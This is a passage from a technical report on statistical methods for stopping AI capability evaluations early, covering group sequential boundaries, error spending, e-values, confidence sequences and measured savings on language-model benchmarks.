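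The evaluator can set the clearing cutoff by repeating the calculation in the other direction, starting from an assumed success rate of 40%. A test with 60 attempts then clears the model if it has at most 0.4*n* − 6.49 successes after *n* attempts, which means at most 1 of 20, 9 of 40 or 17 of 60. The last clearing cutoff is one below the last flagging cutoff, so the test always either clears or flags the model.

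The table compares the designs using exact binomial calculations. The figures for Wald's test are the ones given earlier.

| Design | Maximum attempts | Average at 20% | Average at 40% | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look at the end | 60 | 60 | 60 | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| Three looks, early flags only | 60 | 59.5 | 39.3 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| Three looks, early flags and clearances | 60 | 43.5 | 39.0 | 4.7% | 4.4% |
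| Wald's test | none | 31 | 28 | 3.9% | 4.4% |

Adding the clearing boundary saves 16 attempts on average when the model is safe. Most of these savings come at the second look, which clears 66% of safe models. The first look clears only 7%, because as few as one success in 20 attempts is rare even at a 20% rate.

Wald's test still needs fewer attempts on average at both rates. If the true rate is 30%, however, the three-look design averages about 49 attempts, roughly as many as Wald's test, and never uses more than 60.

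### Binding and non-binding boundaries

A futility boundary is *binding* if the evaluator must stop on reaching it, and *non-binding* if the evaluator may continue. As in Simon's trials, stopping early lowers the false alarm rate because it prevents some results from crossing the final cutoff by chance. This is why the rate in the table falls from 4.9% to 4.7% when the clearing boundary is used.

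An evaluator could use those 0.2 points to lower a flagging cutoff slightly, but the lower cutoff is valid only if they stop at every clearance. If they sometimes continue, because the result looks odd or a manager wants more data, the false alarm rate rises above the planned limit. With a non-binding boundary, the evaluator calculates the flagging cutoffs as though early clearances never happened, so the limit holds whether or not they stop.

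In drug trials, the main concern is approving a drug that doesn't work, so continuing past a futility boundary matters mainly because of its effect on false alarms. In a test for dangerous abilities, it matters at least as much that a developer might keep testing after an early flag and accept a clearance at the end. In the 60-attempt design, this would raise the miss rate from 4.4% to 4.6%. The false alarm and miss rates therefore both stay under 5% even if the evaluator ignores early flags or early clearances, provided they don't add attempts beyond the planned 60.

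### Spending the error allowance

Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's original boundaries require evenly spaced looks, but real schedules often slip. Lan and DeMets solved this in 1983 with *error spending*. The evaluator decides in advance how much of the allowed false alarm rate may be used by each point in the test, then calculates the boundary for each look when it takes place.

Let *t* be the fraction of the planned data collected so far. For a one-sided 5% test, a common choice that behaves like the O'Brien-Fleming rule is

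*f*(*t*) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√*t*)

where Φ is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below a given value. The function allows the test to use 0.07% after a third of the data, 1.6% after two thirds and the full 5% at the end.

Suppose the evaluator planned to look after 20 of the 60 attempts, but the batch finished late and the first results cover 25. The steps are:

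1. The fraction *t* is 25/60, so the test may have used at most 0.24% by now.
2. A safe model succeeds at least 11 times in 25 with a probability of 0.56%, which is too much, and at least 12 times with a probability of 0.15%. The cutoff is therefore 12.
3. At the next look, after 40 attempts, the allowance is 1.64%, and the test has used 0.15%. The evaluator finds the lowest cutoff at which a safe model that wasn't flagged at the first look has at most a 1.49% chance of being flagged now. This is 15 successes.
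4. At the end, the allowance is 5%, and the same calculation gives a cutoff of 18.

The evaluator needed to know the planned total of 60 in advance, because *t* depends on it, but not when or how often they would look. The evaluator can spend the allowed miss rate in the same way to get clearing boundaries.

Error spending requires that the timing of looks not depend on the results. For example, an evaluator might see 9 successes in 20 attempts, one short of the number needed to flag the model, and schedule an extra look five attempts later to see if the model reaches the threshold. The calculation above then no longer applies, and the false alarm rate can exceed 5%. An evaluator who wants to look whenever they like needs a method that stays valid for unlimited looks.

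### Why three stages can be enough

Each additional look brings a group sequential test closer to Wald's. Lorden proved in 1983 that, as the allowed error rates shrink toward zero, three well-chosen stages are enough to match the average number of observations of the best fully sequential test, to a first approximation.

The reason is that Wald's running total becomes more predictable over long runs. With very small error rates, the boundaries are far away, and the total drifts toward one of them at a steady average speed. Random variation changes the arrival time by only a small proportion. An evaluator who knows the drift for an alarming model can estimate when the total will reach the "flag" boundary and schedule a look slightly later. Another look, timed the same way for a safe model, can clear it.

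The third stage is for runs in which the total hasn't reached either boundary when expected. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe Lorden's finding that the last stage of an efficient test has a negligible effect on the average sample size but is still necessary. One stage is never enough, and two are enough only under a symmetry condition, roughly that confirming either hypothesis takes the same number of observations.

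*Signal Recovery With Multistage Tests And Without Sparsity Constraints* (2022) describes Lorden's test as having two opportunities to accept the null hypothesis and two to reject it. One of each comes early, and the other two come at the final stage.

Xing and Fellouris give a recipe for choosing the stage sizes. It starts from any fixed test that controls both error rates, and works as follows for a test of "safe" against "dangerous":

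1. The early chance to flag uses a fixed test with a very low false alarm rate but a fairly high miss rate, which makes it short.
2. The early chance to clear uses a fixed test with a very low miss rate but a fairly high false alarm rate.
3. The final stage uses a fixed test with very low rates for both.

The test can flag a safe model at only two points, so the overall false alarm rate is at most the sum of the rates at those two points. The same is true of misses. If the evaluator gives each point half of each allowed error rate, the whole test stays within its limits.

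For the 20/40 example with 0.1% error rates, the normal approximation used earlier puts the three looks after 75, 95 and 215 attempts. The first look can only flag the model, and the second can only clear it. These numbers allow each early look a 20% chance of failing to stop the test when it should.

| True success rate | Three stages | Wald's test | Fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 119 | 75 | 190 |
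| 29.3% | 184 | 239 | 190 |
| 40% | 103 | 66 | 190 |

At the two rates it was designed for, the three-stage test takes more than 1.5 times as many attempts as Wald's, even with error rates as low as one in a thousand. Lorden's result describes a limit, and practical tests are far from it. But the three-stage test does better than Wald's at a 29.3% rate, where Wald's is at its worst. There it averages slightly fewer attempts than the fixed test, and it always stops by the 215th attempt. Xing and Fellouris prove more generally that, when the allowed error rates are small enough, their tests are much more robust than Wald's to a true value between the two hypotheses.

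Xing and Fellouris also extend Lorden's theorem, which doesn't hold if one error rate shrinks much faster than the other. Their three-stage test allows more of an imbalance, and their two four-stage tests allow more still. This matters for evaluating AI models because an evaluator might tolerate 5% false alarms but only 0.01% misses.

Second, observations don't have to be independent. The recipe requires only the size and cutoff of a fixed test that works, and the evaluator can estimate these by simulation if there is no formula. Xing and Fellouris apply it to data in which each observation depends on the previous one. An evaluator could do something similar when attempts are correlated within tasks, if they can simulate that correlation realistically.

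The recipe fixes the stage sizes in advance, so it can't adapt to the model's true rate. Lorden also designed an adaptive version, which estimates the rate in the first stage and then sets the size of the second stage close to the average number of observations that an optimal sequential test would use at that rate. *Efficient three-stage t-tests* extends this to the common case in which the tester has to estimate the variance of the data as well as their average.

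### What drug regulators ask for

Regulators have decades of experience with tests that can stop early. The main international guidance under development is *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), from ICH, a council of drug regulators and pharmaceutical industry groups. It defines an adaptive design as one that allows planned changes to a trial based on an interim analysis of the data. A group sequential trial is a simple example.

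The draft deals with principles and doesn't recommend specific boundaries. Before the trial starts, the company running it has to specify the number and timing of interim analyses, the methods for analyzing the data, and the rule it expects to follow. To control false alarms, it also has to decide in advance what results would justify stopping early for success. ICH warns that the usual analysis can more than double the false alarm rate in a design that changes the sample size based on the estimated effect.

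Stopping early distorts estimates even when the boundaries are correct. Trials stop early for success because their results are extreme, and ICH notes that this can bias the estimated effect. In the 20/40 example, suppose a model has a true success rate of 40%, and the evaluator flags it after 20 attempts because it succeeded at least 10 times. The average observed rate in such runs is 54%. An evaluator who published the observed rate as the model's ability would overstate it by 14 points on average, although the flag would be correct.

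ICH generally recommends methods that remain valid if the company departs from its planned rule, and the reasoning is the same as for non-binding boundaries. For example, a drug that meets its target early may have an unexpected side effect, and the people monitoring the trial need to be able to take that into account. An independent committee usually does this monitoring, so that the company's staff don't see interim results and change how they run the trial.

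Adaptive designs don't suit every trial. ICH gives the example of a trial that enrolls patients quickly but takes a long time to measure their outcomes, so most patients have joined before the first results arrive. AI evaluators can face the same problem. If a laboratory starts all 60 attempts at once, checking the results of the first 20 saves no attempts unless the laboratory can cancel the rest.

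In the draft, ICH asks for a "clear and compelling justification" for using an adaptive design, including a comparison with alternatives. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that industry groups praised the guideline overall but objected to having to do more to justify an adaptive trial than an ordinary one. The draft does treat simple designs more leniently. ICH says in it that a carefully planned interim analysis with preset stopping rules and an independent committee may add very little uncertainty.

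E20 is not yet final. ICH endorsed the draft for public comment in June 2025. According to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026), the ICH Assembly adopted one final guideline in June 2026, on a different subject, and will meet next in November. The draft doesn't replace existing regional rules, which in the United States include the Food and Drug Administration's November 2019 guidance on adaptive designs. On Biostatistics (2025), a statistics blog, compares that guidance with the draft.

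## Anytime-valid tests: e-values and confidence sequences

A group sequential test keeps its stated error rate only if the results don't influence when the evaluator looks at the data. With an *anytime-valid* test, the evaluator can check the evidence after every attempt, stop for any reason, or add unplanned attempts, and the false alarm rate still stays within its limit.

### Evidence as money won by betting

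Anytime-valid tests measure evidence as money won by betting against the null hypothesis. In the 20/40 example, a skeptic who doubts that the model's success rate is only 20% pays $1 before an attempt for a ticket that returns $2 if the model succeeds and $0.75 if it fails. If the rate is 20%, the ticket returns 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = $1 on average, so the bet is fair. If the rate is 40%, it returns $1.25 on average. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the rate is above 20%.

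The ticket's payoff is an *e-value*, a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true (Ramdas and Wang, 2024, *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*). The skeptic starts with $1 and puts all her money into new tickets before every attempt. A success doubles her money and a failure cuts it by a quarter, so six successes in nine attempts leave her with $27. Wald's test multiplies the likelihood ratio by the same two factors, so the ratio always equals the number of dollars she has.

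Statisticians call such a fortune a *test martingale*. It starts at 1, never falls below zero, and, if the null hypothesis is true, its average after the next bet equals its current value. The broader term *e-process* covers any running measure of evidence whose average when the tester stops is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, whatever the stopping rule.

Many other tickets would be fair, but most would build up evidence more slowly. A ticket that pays $5 for a success and nothing for a failure also returns $1 on average at a 20% rate. At a 40% rate it returns $2 on average, more than the original ticket, but the skeptic loses all her money at the first failure. Because payoffs multiply, she does best in the long run by maximizing the average logarithm of the payoff, a rule that John Kelly proposed in 1956. The likelihood ratio achieves this maximum, and at a 40% rate her money grows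 by about 11% per attempt in the long run.

### Ville's inequality

Suppose the evaluator flags the model when the skeptic's fortune reaches $20. To see how often this happens to an acceptable model, let the skeptic quit as soon as she has $20, or after *n* attempts. Let *q* be the probability that she reaches $20 within *n* attempts if the true rate is 20%.

1. Every bet is fair, and quitting is just a decision to stop betting, so her average final fortune is $1.
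2. In a share *q* of runs she finishes with at least $20, and in the rest with at least $0, so her average final fortune is at least 20*q*.
3. Therefore 20*q* ≤ 1, and *q* is at most 5%.

The limit is the same for every *n*, so it also holds if she bets forever. With a target of 1/α instead of 20, the same argument gives a false alarm rate of at most α. This result, *Ville's inequality*, limits the chance that the fortune ever reaches the target, so it doesn't matter how often the evaluator looks or why they stop. In the 20/40 example the actual chance is about 3.8%, because the fortune usually overshoots $20.

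A p-value has no such protection. Ramdas and Wang illustrate this with Bob, who plans an experiment with 10,000 coin tosses, looks once at the halfway point, continues, and ends with a p-value of 0.04. When his boss asks what he would have done if more than 4,800 of the first 5,000 tosses had been tails, Bob says he would have stopped. His p-value is therefore wrong, because the calculation assumed that he would always collect all 10,000 tosses. An e-process would have been valid even though he might have stopped early.

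The French mathematician Jean Ville published the inequality in 1939. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) reports that Herbert Robbins and Donald Darling developed it in the 1960s into tests and intervals that are valid at any time, but that few statisticians worked on these ideas until about 2017. Interest then grew quickly through work by Howard, Ramdas, Shafer, Vovk, Grünwald and others. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, calls this the period's most technically novel development. One reason for the interest is that peeking is common. Ramdas and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking if their results were significant.

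### A test without a lower boundary

If the model's true success rate is 40%, the logarithm of the skeptic's fortune grows by an average of 0.105 per attempt. Her fortune must reach 20, whose logarithm is 2.996, so she needs about 29 attempts on average, or about 31 allowing for overshoot. Wald's test averages 28 attempts. It is slightly faster because its upper boundary is 19 rather than 20, and because its average includes short runs that end by wrongly clearing the model.

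The two tests differ more when the model is safe. Wald's test has a lower boundary and clears a model with a 20% rate after about 31 attempts on average. The skeptic's test can only flag a model, not clear it. At a 20% rate her fortune shrinks, typically to about a hundredth of a cent after 100 attempts, and in about 96% of runs the test never ends. The evaluator can stop at any point without raising the false alarm rate, but the result is then "not flagged", which is weaker than "cleared".

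Robbins and Darling called such designs *tests of power one*, because a test that can run forever is certain to flag a dangerous model eventually. Here that holds for any rate above 29.3%. Below that, the skeptic's money tends to shrink, even at 25%, because she chose her tickets for a 40% rate.

To clear models as well, the evaluator can add a second skeptic who doubts that the success rate is as high as 40%. Her ticket pays $0.50 for a success and $1.33 for a failure, which is fair at a 40% rate. Flagging a model when the first skeptic reaches $20 and clearing it when the second does is the same as Wald's test with boundaries of 20 and 1/20. Ramdas and Wang explain that Wald wanted a single stopping rule that leads to a decision, whereas an e-process, such as a skeptic's running total, is valid evidence at every point. An evaluator whose budget runs out when the first skeptic has $8 can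 still report an e-value of 8.

### Confidence sequences

An evaluator may want a range of plausible success rates instead of a verdict. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true rate 95% of the time if the evaluator calculates it once, at a planned sample size. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each attempt, constructed so that there is a 95% probability that every interval contains the true rate.

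To build a confidence sequence, the evaluator runs a separate betting game against every possible rate *m* and discards a rate once the skeptic betting against it has $20. By Ville's inequality, the skeptic betting against the true rate reaches $20 at most 5% of the time, so the evaluator discards the true rate no more often than that.

The skeptics don't know the true rate, so they have to estimate it as they go. If the model has succeeded *s* times in *n* attempts, a simple estimate of the chance that it succeeds next is *g* = (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which starts at one half and adapts to the results. In the game against rate *m*, the ticket pays *g*/*m* for a success and (1 − *g*)/(1 − *m*) for a failure. This is fair if the true rate is *m*. Multiplying all the payoffs gives the fortune after *n* attempts:

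fortune against *m* = 1 / [(*n* + 1) × *P*ₘ(*s*)]

Here *P*ₘ(*s*) is the binomial probability of exactly *s* successes in *n* attempts at rate *m*. The 95% confidence sequence therefore contains every rate for which this probability is above 0.05/(*n* + 1). After 24 successes in 60 attempts, it runs from 22% to 60%.

The table compares its width with those of other intervals when the model has succeeded 40% of the time. The group sequential columns use the standard two-sided boundaries for three looks, which are 2.29 at every look for Pocock's rule and 3.47, 2.45 and 2.00 for the O'Brien-Fleming rule. All columns except the last use the normal approximation, which is rough at 20 attempts.

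| Attempts | One planned look | Three looks, Pocock | Three looks, O'Brien-Fleming | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43 points | 50 points | 76 points | 58 points |
| 40 | 30 points | 35 points | 38 points | 45 points |
| 60 | 25 points | 29 points | 25 points | 38 points |

At 60 attempts, the confidence sequence is about as wide as an ordinary interval from 26 attempts. It is narrower than the O'Brien-Fleming interval at the first look, where that rule allows almost no error. The ratio of the confidence sequence's width to that of an ordinary interval grows slowly as data accumulate, reaching about 1.8 after 600 attempts and 1.9 after 6,000.

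### When there are only a few looks

Allowing unlimited looks also makes it harder to detect a dangerous model within a fixed number of attempts. Suppose the evaluator can run at most 60 attempts and checks the skeptic's fortune after each one. For roughly one in nine models with a 40% success rate, the fortune would not reach $20 within those 60 attempts. Lowering this miss rate to 5% requires a limit of about 80 attempts, compared with 60 for the fixed test.

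The loss is greater if the evaluator takes few looks but keeps the $20 target. The next table uses exact binomial calculations to compare two tests with looks after 20, 40 and 60 attempts.

| Rule for flagging | Successes needed at each look | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group sequential, early flags only | 10, 14, 18 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| Fortune of at least $20 | 9, 15, 21 | 1.8% | 14.5% |

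The $20 target covers extra looks at the data that this evaluator never takes, which leaves most of the 5% allowance unused and more than triples the miss rate. When the schedule is short and certain, a group sequential test is clearly better. An e-process is worth the higher miss rate when nobody can commit to a schedule, or when somebody may later want to add data.

The stricter target produces stronger evidence. The fixed test flags a model that succeeds 18 times in 60, but that result is only 1.5 times as probable at a 40% success rate as at 20%. Ramdas and Wang give a more extreme example, which tests whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time. With 280 tosses and 5% error rates, the best fixed test rejects the fair coin at 154 heads, although that result is slightly more probable for a fair coin than for the biased one.

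Ramdas and Wang acknowledge that people who use typical e-values in procedures designed for p-values may find them less powerful. They explain that these e-values maximize growth, not the chance of crossing a threshold on a set date. Any ordinary 5% test can be turned into an e-value with no loss of power by assigning 20 if the test rejects and 0 if it doesn't. But as *E-Statistics, Group Invariance and Anytime Valid Testing* (2022) points out, an e-value that can be zero is useless for adding evidence later, because once it is zero, the product stays zero whatever it is multiplied by.

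### Carrying evidence from one stage to the next

Statisticians distinguish stopping one experiment early from *optional continuation*, which means deciding to run another experiment after seeing the results of the first. In Ramdas and Wang's example, a scientist tosses a coin 280 times and fails to reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair. An ordinary test has then used up its allowed error, so more tosses can't help. If the scientist had calculated an e-value instead, anyone could toss the coin 50 more times, calculate a second e-value from the new tosses, and multiply the two.

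Multiplying the two e-values is valid because, under the null hypothesis, the second averages at most 1 whatever the first result was. If the first e-value is 5, for example, the product averages at most 5. Since the first e-value also averages at most 1 under the null, so does the product. The decision to run a second experiment can depend on the first result in any way, and if there is no second experiment, the first e-value is the final e-value.

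The same is not true of p-values. Suppose a scientist rejects the null hypothesis if the first p-value is at most 0.05, gives up if it is above 0.5, and otherwise runs a second experiment and combines the two p-values by Fisher's method. At the 5% level, Fisher's method rejects when the product of the p-values is at most 0.0087. The first experiment has a 5% false alarm rate and the second adds 0.0087 × ln(0.5/0.05), or 2%, for a total of 7%. Ramdas and Wang explain that the second p-value isn't independent of the first, even though it comes from new data, because it would not exist if the first had come out differently.

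They describe how e-values could work for an expensive vaccine. Country A runs a trial with promising results. Country B runs its own and multiplies the two e-values. Country C, which had not planned a trial, is then persuaded to run a third. A rich country might start vaccinating when the combined e-value passes 20, while a poorer one that ran no trial of its own might wait until it passes 100.

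An evaluator could combine a screening stage and a confirming stage in the same way. If a model gets an e-value of 5 on an automated test and 4 in a later human trial, the combined e-value is 20. This works only under several conditions:

- The evaluator chooses how to calculate the second e-value before seeing the second batch of data, although the choice may depend on the first batch.
- Every batch counts, including those with e-values below 1. An evaluator who drops a disappointing batch no longer has a valid e-value.
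- No batch has an e-value of zero. If that is possible, the evaluator can agree beforehand to replace each e-value *E* with (1 + *E*)/2, so that no batch can destroy more than half of the existing evidence.
- All stages test the same null hypothesis. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) notes that the trials may use different alternatives as long as they share the null.

The last condition is the hardest to meet when the two tests measure different things. The automated test might treat a 20% success rate on practice servers as acceptable, while the human trial measures how much the model helps people. The product of the two e-values is evidence against "this model is safe" only if every safe model would meet both standards. If a safe model could succeed on 40% of the practice servers, a large e-value from the automated test would not be evidence of danger.

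### Null hypotheses that cover many possibilities

As with Wald's test, the null hypothesis can be widened from exactly 20% to all rates up to 20%, because the skeptic's ticket loses money on average at lower rates.

The skeptic can also bet when graders give partial credit. If each attempt is scored between 0 and 1, the skeptic can buy a ticket that pays 1 + 1.25 × (score − 0.2). It still pays $2 for a full success and $0.75 for a failure, and it is fair for any pattern of scores that averages 0.2. The factor 1.25 sets the size of the bet, and the best size depends on the alternative. *Optimal e-values for testing the mean of a bounded random variable* (Arnold, 2026) derives the bet with the best worst-case growth over a range of alternatives. Ramdas and Wang find this aim rather pessimistic, since such a bet doesn't adapt when the true alternative is easier to detect.

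Testing whether two models have the same success rate is harder when that rate is unknown. The null hypothesis then includes every possible common rate, and a bet that is fair at one rate may be profitable at another. The skeptic can bet separately against each rate and claim only the smallest of her fortunes. This smallest fortune is always an e-process, because it can't exceed her fortune from betting against the true rate.

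*Universal inference* is a practical version of this idea. The tester predicts each result using only earlier data. The e-value is the probability of the results under those predictions, divided by their probability under the member of the null hypothesis that best fits all the data. The method is valid under very general conditions but wastes some evidence. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) proved that e-values exist for completely general null hypotheses and characterized those that grow fastest. However, Ramdas and Wang note that with the fastest-growing e-values, widening the null hypothesis can increase the evidence against it, which doesn't happen with universal inference.

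### Tasks of unequal difficulty

A benchmark usually mixes easy and hard tasks, and the order in which the evaluator runs them can invalidate the bet. Suppose a model always solves 10 of 50 tasks and never solves the rest. Its average of 20% is acceptable, but if the evaluator starts with the easy tasks, the skeptic has $32 after five attempts and the evaluator flags the model. If the evaluator instead picks each task at random from all 50, every attempt has a 20% chance of success and the bet is fair.

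Repeated attempts at one task cause the same problem here as in Wald's test. The evaluator can avoid it by averaging the attempts at each randomly chosen task into one score and betting on that score with the partial-credit ticket. Five successes on the same task then double the skeptic's money once instead of five times.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, try to improve on random selection. They use earlier models' records to predict which questions the new model will answer correctly, then choose questions that should shrink the confidence sequence fastest. Their calculation corrects for each question's chance of selection, so the sequence remains valid even if the predictions are wrong. But with this correction, a rarely selected question has a large effect when it does come up, so the skeptic has to bet less to avoid going broke. Purely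 random selection sometimes did better.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to combine different categories of task. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares two designs for estimating a weighted average across categories. A *pooled* design draws tasks from the categories in proportion to their weights and builds one confidence sequence. A *stratified* design builds a confidence sequence for each category and adds them up. With *J* equally weighted categories, the stratified interval is at least √*J* times as wide as the pooled one. With four categories, it is at least twice as wide, and a test based on it needs roughly four times as many observations.

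The best way to divide attempts among categories also changes in a stratified design. Neyman allocation divides them in proportion to each category's weight times its spread. Hait shows that when the tester adds up confidence sequences, attempts should be proportional to that product raised to the power 2/3, because the tester is adding widths instead of variances. If two categories have weights of 80% and 20% and equal spread, the smaller one should get about 28% of the attempts.

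Hait recommends pooling when the evaluator needs only one average, and stratifying when they must report each category or may change the weights later. For dangerous abilities, the average is often the wrong thing to measure. A model that succeeds 60% of the time at one kind of attack and never at three others averages 15%, which would pass a 20% limit.

Testing whether any category is dangerous takes far fewer attempts than estimating the average from separate intervals. The average of several e-processes is also an e-process, so the evaluator can run one game per category and flag the model when the average fortune reaches $20. With four categories, a fortune of $80 in one of them is enough. If the model has a 40% success rate in that category, reaching $80 takes about 42 attempts there, ignoring overshoot, compared with 29 to reach $20. The attempts in the other three categories are additional.

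## What early stopping saves in language-model evaluations

Most of the savings described so far come from calculations. Several research groups have also measured the savings from early stopping on real language-model evaluations, where the data are less tidy than a series of independent attempts.

An evaluation suite contains several benchmarks of many questions each, and the model often attempts each question several times because its answers vary. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) gives the example of a suite with 200 benchmarks of 1,000 questions each, which takes a million model calls if the model answers every question five times.

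### Repeated attempts at the same question

Ten attempts at one question mostly show how well the model does on that question. Suppose a benchmark has *N* questions, drawn at random from everything that tests a certain skill, and the model attempts each one *r* times. The variance of its average score is

*V* = *B*/*N* + *W*/(*Nr*)

where *B* is the variance of the model's success rate between questions and *W* is the average variance of single attempts at the same question. More attempts per question shrink only the second term.

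For example, suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of half the possible questions and a 10% chance of solving each of the others, so *B* is 0.16 and *W* is 0.09. With 200 questions and one attempt at each, the standard error of its score is 3.5 percentage points. With ten attempts at each, it is 2.9 points. If the evaluator spent the same 2,000 attempts on 2,000 different questions, the standard error would be 1.1 points. Ten attempts at each of 200 questions therefore measure the skill about as precisely as single attempts at 296 different questions. An evaluator who only wants the model's score on those exact 200 questions can ignore the first term, because the questions are then the whole population, not a sample.

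Averaging the attempts at each question into one score, the remedy described earlier for betting tests, also applies here. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether vision-language models understand price charts, averages results from the same asset and date into one score.

The questions also have to come in random order, since a test that stops early might otherwise include only the easy ones. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, can shuffle questions, but the evaluator has to turn the option on.

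### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Pilditch's paper presents optstop, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The package stops an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough, as measured by the width of its *credible interval*. A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data and some starting assumptions.

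For questions with right or wrong answers, it works as follows:

1. After each batch of attempts, the package fits a model in which every question has its own success rate and all of these rates come from a shared distribution. A question with few attempts borrows information from the others.
2. It calculates a credible interval for the average success rate, by default with 97% probability.
3. It stops the benchmark when this interval is narrower than a width that the evaluator chose in advance. It can also stop repeating a single question once the interval for that question is narrow enough.

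If the interval has almost stopped shrinking, the package can also stop before reaching the target width.

Pilditch tested the package in nine settings, each with about 200 questions, ten attempts per question, and a target width of 5 percentage points. Three settings scored answers as right or wrong, using GPT-3.5 Turbo on hard math problems (about 5% correct) and GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions (50%) and a general knowledge benchmark (83%). In the other six, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote texts under tight, moderate or loose length limits, which gave low, medium and high scores. Three of these used a scale from 0 to 10, and three used continuous scores. The table shows the share of planned attempts that the package would have skipped.

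| Type of score | Low performance | Middle performance | High performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 84% | 59% | 77% |
| Scale from 0 to 10 | 75% | 57% | 92% |
| Continuous | 97% | 93% | 95% |

The settings with continuous scores needed only 54 to 142 attempts, because a continuous score gives more information about performance than a single right or wrong answer. Among the right-or-wrong settings, the one with a success rate near 50% needed the most attempts because its results vary most.

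To check accuracy, Pilditch ran all the planned attempts and recorded where the package would have stopped. On a scale from 0 to 1, the early score differed from the full score by 0.006 on average and by at most 0.022. In a stricter question-by-question comparison, the early and full results were equivalent within preset margins in six of the nine settings and inconclusive in the other three. Pooling all nine gave an average difference of 0.0003, with a 97% interval from −0.002 to 0.003.

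The savings depend heavily on the original plan. All three right-or-wrong settings needed more than 300 attempts, as did two of the three that used the 0-to-10 scale. If the plan had been one attempt at each of the 200 questions, early stopping would probably have saved nothing in these five settings. Pilditch also looked at fixed samples of the same size as the early-stopped ones, taken in random order. Their scores differed from the full score by at most 0.017 in the right-or-wrong settings and 0.003 in the 0-to-10 settings. The package is therefore mainly useful for finding out how many attempts are enough, which an evaluator with a fixed sample has to guess.

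### What a narrow interval leaves open

A narrow interval can still miss the true value. Pilditch simulated benchmarks with 20 to 100 questions and ten attempts at each. Intervals meant to contain the true average 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the gap to small samples and to the difficulty of estimating an average over a wider population of questions.

The variance formula above suggests a more specific explanation. The package averages the success rates of the questions that the model attempted, so its interval accounts for random variation in the attempts but not in which questions the benchmark includes. In the simulation, these two sources contributed equal variance. The true standard error was therefore √2 times the one the interval used, and a 94% interval that is too narrow by that factor contains the true value 82% of the time. This matters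 for a test of a dangerous ability because the evaluator usually wants to know about the ability in general.

Stopping at a chosen precision also does not hold the rate of misses or false alarms to a chosen limit. In the 20/40 example, suppose the evaluator stops when a 95% interval reaches a certain width and flags the model if its estimated success rate is at least 30%. The evaluator will miss a model with a true rate of 40% about 2.5% of the time if the width is 20 points, and about 16% of the time if it is 40 points.

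Estimating a rate precisely can also take far more attempts than deciding whether to flag a model. If the true rate is 40%, a 97% interval 5 points wide takes about 1,800 independent attempts, whereas Wald's test needs 28 on average to choose between an acceptable rate of 20% and an alarming rate of 40%. If the true rate is 30%, the narrow interval would show that the model lies between those two rates, which may be useful, but the evaluator would still have to decide whether to flag it.

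Arviv and colleagues list a rule closer to what a safety evaluator needs. The test stops once the whole interval is above or below a set threshold. This rule limits errors only if the interval remains valid under repeated looks, as group sequential intervals and confidence sequences do.

### Savings on leaderboards

Arviv and colleagues replayed the records of 206 vision-language models on a benchmark of about 14,400 examples, using Pocock boundaries with a look after every 100 examples. The number of examples needed depends on how precise the score has to be.

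| Precision of the score | Share of the benchmark needed |
|---|---|
| ±3 points | 15% |
| ±2.5 points | 20% |
| ±2 points | 30% |
| ±1.5 points | about 50% |

Beyond that point, more examples help very little. Going from 8,000 examples to all 14,400 narrows the interval from 2.9 points to 2.7. The benchmark score averages several datasets with equal weight, so the smallest and most variable datasets limit its precision.

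When two models are compared, the saving depends on the gap between their scores. Arviv and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs from the top 50 models. When the gap was larger than 2 points, stopping early usually saved at least 60% of the examples. When it was smaller than 1.2 points, the test typically ran through the whole benchmark without separating the models. The sequential test separated 76% of all the pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55%. This comparison favors the sequential test because it could use up to twelve times as many examples on a difficult pair. The experiment did not correct for the number of comparisons, so some of the 76% could be false alarms.

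Early stopping can save more in a screening stage, where evaluators only want to discard weak models. When Arviv and colleagues dropped any model that was clearly below 60 points and estimated the rest to within ±2 points, they needed 30% of the full budget, compared with 50% without the threshold.

*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) also finds that early stopping saves less when models' scores are close. It used 6.2% of the full evaluation to identify the top three of 395 language models on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, because most models were far from the top. Identifying the top three among only the twenty highest-scoring models took 31% of their full evaluation. Halfway through the benchmark, it had settled only half of the comparisons among those twenty.

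Savings are harder to find for AI agents, whose attempts can take hours. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes using Wald's test to check whether an update has made an agent worse. In its example, an acceptable agent passes 90% of the time and a worse one 80%, and a fixed test needs about 109 attempts. The paper's calculation gives an average of 52 attempts for Wald's test if the agent is fine and 34 if it has become worse. The second figure seems too low, because with the stated error rates of 5% and 10%, Wald's identity gives about 54 attempts in both cases, or about half as many as the fixed test.

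*EarlyEval* (2026) tries to save work within an attempt by stopping an agent partway through a task and predicting the outcome from what the agent has done so far, using information such as other agents' past attempts. An evaluator using this method to test for a dangerous ability would have to check how often it predicts failure for an agent that would have succeeded if allowed to continue.

### Choosing the questions

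Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers, distinguish methods that decide when to stop from methods that choose which question to ask next. A common way to choose questions is *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams. It assumes that the chance of a safe answer is

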